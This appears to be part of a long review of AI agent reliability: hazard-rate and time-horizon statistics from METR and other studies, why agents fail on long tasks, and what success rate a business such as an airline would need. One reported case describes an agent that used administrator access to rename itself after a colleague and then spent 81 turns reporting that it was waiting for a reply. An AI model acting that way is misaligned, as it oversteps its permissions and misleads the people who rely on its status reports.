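The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as t increases when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model and usually about 0.6. Newer models had about the same k as older ones and improved because their hazard was lower at every length.

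A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. Ord was persuaded instead by the fact that every model departed from a constant hazard in the same direction. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so a feature of those tasks could have affected them all.

The table compares the two curves with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The logistic slope b is 0.85, close to the average of about 0.87 implied by METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

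| | Constant hazard | Weibull (k = 0.6) | Logistic (b = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

All three curves pass through 50% at ten hours but differ at other lengths. An agent with a falling hazard does better than one with a constant hazard on tasks longer than ten hours, but worse on shorter ones. For the airline's one-hour jobs, the expected failure rate is 7% with a constant hazard and 16% with the Weibull curve.

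The logistic and Weibull curves differ most at high success rates. In the table, the logistic 99% horizon is about five times as long as the Weibull one. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord reports a twentyfold gap. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in principle. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If horizons at every success rate double every four months, the agent in the table would need about two years to reach a 99% horizon of ten hours under a constant hazard, two and a half years under the logistic curve, and nearly three and a half under the Weibull.

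Evidence from outside METR is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success fell faster than a constant hazard would predict in tests of ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks. A constant hazard would then predict 33% on tasks about four times as long, but the model managed only 22%. Average success across the ten models, however, fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict, from 76% on short tasks to 51% on the longer ones, instead of to about 34%. The average was slightly higher, at 52%, on the longest tasks, so length cannot have been the only thing that made these tasks hard.

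### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard in METR's curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and the data record whether each run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The airline therefore can't use the curve to justify watching the first hour of a long job and then leaving the agent alone.

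A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the airline's jobs are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The airline sees only the average:

| Task length | Hard jobs | Easy jobs | Average | Constant hazard, starting from the 1-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
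| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than a constant hazard would predict because nearly all the successes on long jobs come from the easy ones. On any particular job, an agent that reaches its eighth hour is no less likely to fail in that hour than it was in its first. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

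Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version. Any logistic curve with a slope b of 1 or less equals the average of some mix of tasks with constant hazards. The slope is this low whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the logistic column of the first table. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises as they go on, if the hazards of tasks of the same length differ only by a multiplying factor and the spread of that factor is the same at every length. Under those assumptions, a fitted Weibull k of 0.6 shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the usual fit gave a k of 0.53, which would look like a steeply falling hazard.

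Tasks of the same length seem to vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's data and found that all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, as Zhao notes. If the runs were independent, this would be expected in about 60% of cases.

### What repeated runs can add

Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. In the mixture above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour job both succeed is

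(0.5² + 0.917²) / 2 = 54.5%

which is exactly the single-run success rate on two-hour jobs. This works for any mixture of constant hazards, because getting through one hour twice carries the same risk as getting through two hours once. If the hazard rose within each task, the chance of two successes would match the single-run rate on tasks less than twice as long. If it fell, the matching tasks would be more than twice as long.

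Zhao applied this test to METR's public results. For the median model in the January 2026 data, the matching tasks were about 1.6 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With constant hazards, it would be four times shorter.

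The evidence that the hazard rises is fragile. Zhao compared runs launched at different times for the five strongest models in METR's older data, and every 95% interval indicated a rising hazard. In the newer data, this comparison was possible for five strong models, and only three showed the same result. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models showed it.

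The test also depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Repeated runs have to be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length. A two-hour task has to behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If it doesn't, the same results could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to settle this. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, though Zhao reports checking the proofs.

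The airline therefore has no good evidence that an agent becomes safer as it proceeds, and only conditional evidence that it becomes less safe.

### How far the 80% horizon can move

An airline is more likely to care about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon, but METR's estimate of the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve. In its March 2026 analysis, METR found that other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

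Much of the difference comes from very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success but strong models occasionally fail. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on a set of tasks and the model succeeds on only 90%, those results are so improbable that the fitting program flattens the whole curve to fit them better. This shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon.

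To show the size of this effect, METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. METR warned in a January note that a model that improves on tasks it solves 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon as a result.

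METR tried several remedies. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, another gave every model the same slope, and others simply smoothed the observed success rates. METR then tested the curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, but METR's usual curve and the Weibull were close behind, so the test gives little reason to choose between the shapes that disagree most at high success rates.

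Errors in the recorded human times also tend to lower the 80% horizon, because it is sensitive to long tasks that METR recorded as shorter than they really are. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which creates a further problem. If an agent succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, a tiny change in its results could move its 80% horizon from one end of the range to the other. The airline would learn more from the success rate on jobs of the length it has in mind.

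### "Typical" and "marginal" horizons

A larger dispute is over what an 80% horizon should mean when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes two versions. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

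Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third are easier and multiply those odds by eight, and a third are harder and divide them by eight. The agent's chance is 97% on the easier tasks and 33% on the harder ones, so its overall success rate is 70%. Its typical 80% horizon is therefore one hour, but its marginal 80% horizon is shorter. The harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, because success can't rise far above 80%. At a 50% chance, the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

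The marginal version is the relevant one for an airline that takes requests as they come. Moss estimated both using a statistical model that gives every task its own difficulty as well as a length:

| Model | METR's 80% horizon | Moss's typical horizon | Moss's marginal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | About 110 minutes | About 5 minutes |

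Moss argued that METR reports something close to the typical horizon and so overstates what models can do at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten.

METR's staff replied in the comments that their method is closer to calculating the marginal horizon. They fit the curve to every run on tasks of a given length, whether easy or hard, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR calculates the typical horizon, but did not accept that it calculates the marginal one.

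Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model. His marginal 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were much shorter. Barry's best guess was that the difference came from tasks whose lengths researchers had estimated without timing anyone. If a task listed at one hour really takes people five, it looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss's model counts such errors as variation in difficulty, while Barry based his horizons only on tasks that people had completed.

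A simpler check supports METR's method. Smoothing the success rates of tasks with similar lengths gives an estimate of the marginal horizon without assuming anything about how their difficulty varies. METR's March figures imply that one such method gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 minutes from the logistic curve. If METR's method overstated the marginal horizon tenfold, these estimates should be far apart. The check covers only one model and uses METR's task lengths, which contain errors, so an 80% horizon could still easily be wrong by a factor of two.

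### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

The 99% horizons in the first table are extrapolated from curves, and METR does not regard such figures as measurements. According to METR's January note, measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. At a 99% success rate, an agent would fail about three of those 300. METR's January 2026 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

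Diversity in test tasks matters because rare failures may come from rare kinds of task. An agent tested on 300 ordinary airline refunds might pass every test and still fail whenever a refund involves a bankrupt partner airline.

The grading would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks in every band were broken or had a wrong answer key, even a flawless agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore wants far fewer than 1% of tasks to have such errors.

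### Comparing agents with people

People do not keep a fixed success rate as tasks get longer either. In the original METR study, human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

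In Hamilton's reanalysis, k was about 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for most models. With these values, if a person and an agent both had a 50% horizon of ten hours, the person would have a 20% chance of succeeding at a 100-hour task and the agent would have a 6% chance. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which can make the hazard appear to fall, as a mixture of tasks can.

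These formulas also look unreliable at high success rates. For the human curve, with a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of ten hours, they give a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is implausibly short.

One proposal is to measure an agent's horizon against the human success rate at each task length, rather than a fixed rate such as 50%. The horizon would then be the length at which the agent's success curve falls below the human curve. On METR's 2025 curves, GPT-5 reached that point at about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon at the time.

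The argument for this measure is that using a fixed success rate can hold agents to a higher standard than people. If the human curve continued in the same way, contractors would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks, so an agent could match them at that length without reaching 50%.

However, when the two curves have similar slopes, small changes in either one can move the crossing point a lot. On METR's original estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 would not fall behind people until tasks reached 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the contractors had succeeded on half of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's curve, the crossing point would be about 36 minutes. METR also reports that the contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their low success rate may understate what people can do.

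An airline could avoid the extrapolation by giving its agent and its staff the same jobs and comparing their success rates separately for ten-minute, one-hour and day-long jobs.

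## Why do agents fail more often on long tasks?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an airline's agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the job. If r is the success rate per step, the chance of getting through n steps is rⁿ. A ten-step refund then succeeds 90% of the time, but a 100-step job, such as rebooking all the passengers on a cancelled flight, succeeds only 37% of the time.

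Small improvements in r greatly extend the length of job the agent can do. Its chance of success falls to 50% after

n = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

steps, which is 69 steps when r is 99% and 693 when r is 99.9%. On a ten-step refund, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90% to 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this arithmetic that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

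Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If the airline's agent repaired half its mistakes, it would complete 61% of its 100-step jobs instead of 37%. But it may also make mistakes more often as a job goes on, because it builds on an earlier mistake or loses track of what it has done.

### Following a plan without making mistakes

Long tasks usually require more planning, which could explain why agents fail at them more often. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

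The study tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, down from almost 100% on the first turn.

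To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when the history had no errors, so a long history alone lowered their accuracy. The models also did worse as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

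Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too did worse after a history with errors. But when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same regardless of how many errors the history contained. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. It may also be because the history left out their earlier reasoning, so they treated each turn as a new problem. Asking models to check their previous answers was less effective, since the checking used up context and introduced new mistakes.

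Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while none of the large models tested could handle more than six without it. Both models now have successors, and an agent with a calculator would not need to do the sums itself.

Self-conditioning matters in tasks where the agent can still recover from a mistake. If seeing its own mistakes made the airline's agent repair only a quarter of them instead of half, its success rate on 100 steps would fall from 61% to 47%. Self-conditioning does not explain why flawless runs are rare, because a run stops being flawless at the first mistake.

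Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to try.

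### Mistakes that go unrepaired

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

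The researchers examined 95 failed runs, mostly from two systems in which several agents work together to answer questions. Claude read each run and labelled where the error began, how it spread and whether any agent noticed it. The error typically began 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record, such as a web page, contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs.

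An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. This was almost inevitable, because the study included only failed runs and traced the error that led to each failure. A run in which the agent fully repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been excluded. Measuring how often agents recover requires labelling errors in successful runs too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) judges each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a successful run can still contain errors.

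Claude's labels are also uncertain. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. When the two disagreed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained a wrong assumption.

A more direct way to find the decisive step is to restart a run from different points and see how often it succeeds. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applied this method to 47 failed coding-agent runs of 40 to 100 steps, on tasks the agents completed 25% to 75% of the time. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. If the risk of failure had been the same at every step, the median would have been between 34% and 46%. However, failed runs tend to run long, and 18 of the 47 continued until they hit the step limit, which makes the decisive step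 look earlier as a share of the run.

Restoring an agent to its state just before an error does not always help. According to Claude's labels, this would have been enough in 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

Long runs can also fail because of the software around the agent (the scaffold). In one part of the collection that Wang and colleagues used, 26 of 58 runs crashed when a content filter blocked a call to the model. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer, although no agent had produced one. People who labelled these runs had mostly blamed an agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

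### From five minutes to two hours

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou measured how agents' success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks in each field at each of four lengths. The shortest tasks take a person up to 5 minutes, and the others take 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. A short task might be converting a small table to another format, and a long one might be adding login checks to a web application. The researchers estimated these times and compared them with their own working times on a sample of the tasks.

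Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, giving 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded on 80–83% of the longest tasks.

Success on short tasks was a poor predictor of success on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but its rate fell to 67% on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both completed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but 55% and 34% of the longest, respectively.

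Agents also received partial credit. Each task had three to six parts, weighted by importance, and an agent's score was the total weight of the parts it completed. On a task to fix a slow database query, for instance, an agent earned 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduced the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that did everything except pass the tests would score 0.80, even though the run would count as a failure.

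| Average partial credit | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30 min–2 h | 2 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, scores halved in software but barely changed in document processing. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. With 97% reliability per step, an agent would complete a 6-step task 83% of the time and a 20-step task 54% of the time. Compounding errors could explain much of the difference between the two fields, though they also differ in other ways. Some models were also stronger in particular fields. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, for example, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of web research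 runs but only 12% of software runs.

Partial credit shows how far a failed run got, but its value depends on the task. An airline's agent that finds the booking, checks the policy and pays the refund to the wrong account has completed most of the steps but left the airline worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Does success fall faster than compounding predicts?

The average success rate across the ten models fell more slowly than rⁿ predicts, although Khanal and colleagues claim the opposite. Their figures for individual models allow a closer test. Khanal and colleagues treat tasks in the second length group as twice as long as the shortest tasks, and tasks in the third as four times as long. If a model succeeds on a share p of the shortest tasks and its errors are independent, it should succeed on p² of the tasks in the second group and p⁴ in the third.

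At double length, six of the ten models did worse than predicted, which fits the claim. At four times the length, eight of the ten did better. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Success on short tasks | Predicted at four times the length | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 30% | 63% |
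| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.4% | 2% |

Only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B fell short of the prediction, and the margins of error are too wide to be confident that either did. The multiplier of four is also doubtful, because it roughly matches the typical number of steps in the software tasks but the human times differ by a much larger factor. A larger multiplier would lower the predictions and make the models look even better in comparison.

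These results don't prove that errors are independent either. As in METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make average success fall more slowly than rⁿ even if every task followed the formula exactly.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster decline to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if the average error rate per step stays the same, this correlation makes success more likely, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. Success would fall faster than rⁿ only if agents that had made no mistakes so far became more likely to make one.

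They also recommend splitting a long task into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They calculate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. But they don't account for the need for every part to succeed, and four parts with a 93% success rate would all succeed only 74% of the time. Splitting a task helps if someone can check each part and have the agent redo the ones that fail. With a perfect check and one independent retry per part, the success rate would be 98%.

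### More steps or a longer history?

As a task gets longer, the agent has to take more steps and also keep track of more text. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two using synthetic tasks, such as updating account balances or making a series of edits to a short piece of text. Models received the same operations in three ways:

- one per turn, with the full history visible
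- one per turn, with only the recent history and a record of the current state
- all together in a single message.

Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with a single message. The difference between the full history and the single message was not statistically significant. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline.

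The experiment shows that trimming the history can backfire, but long histories could still be harmful. Trimming also removes information that the agent may need, and that loss could outweigh any benefit of a shorter history. For example, if the record of the current state contained a mistake, the agent could no longer go back and correct it.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gemma3 12B lasted longer when its history was trimmed to the most recent turns. The model needed only the latest total from the history, so the older turns mostly exposed it to its own errors.

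Other evidence suggests that a long history can make agents less reliable even when the task stays the same. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer series of interactions. Although the information they needed was still available, most of the decline came from agents losing track of the original goal or getting stuck in loops.

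Khanal and colleagues' other scaffold let the agent write notes, which might help it keep the goal in view, and showed it those notes on every turn. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, none of the ten models earned more partial credit with the notes than without them. Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14 and Mistral Small 3.2's by 0.13, while the other eight fell by 0.08 or less.

The researchers suggest that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space. The notes may also have added little, because the agent could still see its conversation history. They might be more useful in jobs so long that the scaffold has to discard early history. An airline would need to test its own scaffold on its own jobs, since these results depend on which information the agent keeps.

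### Do long runs become disorganised?

An agent can also fail by losing any sense of direction. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown, and they try to detect it from the variety of tools an agent uses. They take five tool calls at a time and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ q(i) log₂ q(i)

Here q(i) is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. Entropy is 0 bits if all five use the same tool and 2.32 bits if each uses a different one. A meltdown begins when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

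With five calls, the agent has to use at least four different tools to cross that threshold. An agent that keeps repeating the same search scores zero, although the researchers list looping as a form of meltdown. The airline's agent could look up a booking, read the policy, message the customer, issue the refund and message the customer again. That run is orderly, but it scores 1.92 bits, which is above the threshold.

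DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models on long tasks, had the most meltdowns, in 19% and 13% of runs on the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to stronger models attempting more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. Stronger models might also set off the meltdown alarm just by using a greater variety of tools. The researchers set the alarm's threshold automatically from short runs and have not yet checked it against runs that people have labelled as meltdowns, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

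The researchers' variance amplification factor has a similar problem. It divides the variance of success rates across longer tasks by the variance across shorter ones. The factor was about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest, and they interpret a high value as a sign of capability.

Nearly all of this pattern follows from the average success rates. For pass-or-fail results, variance depends on p(1−p), where p is the success rate, and is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 94% of runs on tasks of up to 30 minutes and 83% on longer ones, so p(1−p) was 2.4 times as large on the longer tasks. The published factor is 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, the ratio and the published factor are both 1.26. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate fell from 18% to 5%, the ratio is 0.31 and the published factor is 0.26. As tasks get longer, a strong model's success rate moves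 closer to 50% and a weak model's moves further away, so the factor adds little information beyond the success rates.

It also measures differences between tasks, so it is a poor measure of whether an agent would repeat its results. Agent A always solves the same six tasks out of ten, so its variance across tasks is high even though its results never change.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to measure how erratic failures are. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another. The share of error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. For pass-or-fail results, it is

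incoherence = Σ p(1−p) / Σ (1−p)

where p is the success rate on each task and the sums run over all tasks. This is the same as the chance that a retry succeeds after a failed run, which is 0% for agent A and 60% for agent B.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, safety questions and, for some of the models, bug-fixing tasks. They usually sampled each question or task at least 30 times. Failures were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer and on bugs where they took more actions. Those questions and bugs were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at each one. Failures were less consistent in the longer attempts, but average scores were similar.

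This doesn't show that taking more actions makes an agent erratic, because running into trouble may lead an agent to take more actions. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on science questions, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made failures erratic, a larger budget should have increased incoherence.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected. An agent that acts in the real world can't easily do this, because actions such as paying a refund can't be repeated and averaged.

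Hägele and colleagues asked whether more capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They expect inconsistent failures to become more common on harder tasks. They also warn that consistent failures could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, but they did not test this.

### Rising errors and a falling hazard

Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Sinha and colleagues also saw accuracy fall as runs went on. In METR's data, the hazard (the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed) appears to fall as tasks get longer. These findings are compatible because the first two describe how accuracy changes during a run, while METR's describes how the hazard varies with task length.

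Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making its first mistake at each step. After that mistake it becomes confused and gets 30% of its steps wrong:

| Step | Runs with no mistake before this step | Error rate in all runs | Error rate in runs with no earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 83% | 7% | 2% |
| 50 | 37% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 14% | 26% | 2% |

The overall error rate rises steeply because more and more runs have already gone wrong. But if one mistake is enough to ruin the task, only the last column affects the success rate, and that column is constant. Averaging over easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall, even though no run becomes safer as it proceeds.

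The fall in accuracy that Mittal describes as a rising hazard may have another cause. If one wrong account balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy will fall even if the agent handles each new operation as well as before. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each addition separately from the previous total.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku in Mittal's experiments. None of these experiments tracked where a current leading model goes wrong in work that takes a person several hours. The closest evidence is Zhao's tentative finding of a rising hazard in METR's repeated runs, but that analysis uses only the final result of each run, so it can't show where a run went wrong.

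Error recovery may matter more for stronger agents. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery. If so, a leading agent might make many small mistakes during a long task and still complete it, and rⁿ would greatly underestimate its success rate.

Researchers could test this by inserting errors into some runs. Zhao suggests combining this with repeated runs of the same task at several lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark with part of this design, using families of related tasks that require more and more steps. An airline could run a similar test by giving its agent groups of 5, 20 and 80 passengers to rebook and planting a wrong booking early in some runs.

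## How reliable must an agent be for real work, and can testing show it?

The success rate an airline should demand from an agent depends mainly on what a failure costs. In the earlier handover example, a wrong refund cost $100 and staff could handle the case for $10, so the agent was worth using only when its chance of success was above 90%. For any job, the rule is

required success rate = 1 − (cost of having a person do the job) / (cost of a failure)

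The cost of using a person includes the person's own mistakes. The formula ignores what it costs to run the agent.

| Cost of a failure, compared with having a person do the job | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 50 times | 98% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

METR's January note gives 98% as the required reliability for some critical, hard-to-check tasks. That requirement is therefore right when a failure costs fifty times as much as paying a person to do the task.

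The required success rate falls if the airline can catch and undo failures. Suppose a wrong refund costs $500 once paid, so the agent needs a 98% success rate. If the airline catches 90% of wrong refunds before payment and spends $20 correcting each one, the average failure costs (0.1 × $500) + (0.9 × $20) = $68, and an 85% success rate is enough.

Catching failures also costs money. If staff spend $3 reviewing each refund, the required success rate goes back up to 90%. If a review takes as long as doing the refund from scratch, the agent saves nothing even if it never fails. METR's note makes a similar point about research, where measuring how much an agent speeds up the work would require counting the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves.

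### Assisting a person or replacing one

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that augment a person's work and agents that automate it. Coding assistants are in the first group because a programmer reviews their code before using it, while customer-service chatbots are in the second because their replies go directly to customers. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without human review, and that such review explains how coding assistants became so widely used despite their mistakes.

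A reviewer helps only by catching mistakes. If an agent handles 90% of refunds correctly and staff catch 80% of its errors, 98% of refunds end up right. If the agent handled only 60% correctly, staff would have to catch 95% of its errors for the same result. Reviewers may become less careful as mistakes become rarer. If the agent improved from 90% to 95% but staff then caught only 40% of its errors, 3% of refunds would go wrong instead of 2%.

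The airline also remains responsible for whatever an automated agent tells customers. Rabanser and colleagues cite a report on a British Columbia tribunal that confirmed companies are liable for the information their chatbots provide.

### What retries add

Retrying can make up for a low success rate if the airline can tell a correct result from a wrong one. Agent B succeeds in 60% of runs, so it fails three times in a row only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. With a dependable check, the airline gets a correct result within three attempts about 94% of the time.

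Without a way to check the three results, the airline's chance of picking a correct one is still 60%. A majority vote on an approve-or-deny decision would raise that only to 65%. For agent A, which always fails the same four tasks out of ten, three attempts would leave the success rate at 60% even with a perfect check.

Most checks are imperfect. The table shows what happens if agent B gets up to three attempts and the airline uses the first result that passes a check. The check always passes correct results but also passes some wrong ones.

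| Share of wrong results that pass the check | Airline uses a correct result | Airline uses a wrong result | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 25% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

If a quarter of wrong results pass the check, even unlimited attempts would give a correct result only 86% of the time. To do better, the airline would need a better check or a better agent. A second model is a weak check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

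In software, tests can serve as the check, but only for the behaviour they cover. A patch might pass every test and still be unacceptable to the program's maintainers, for example because it duplicates existing code. Retrying until the tests pass would not fix that. Retrying is also harder for the refund agent, because it must make its attempts in a test copy of the booking system or stop before paying.

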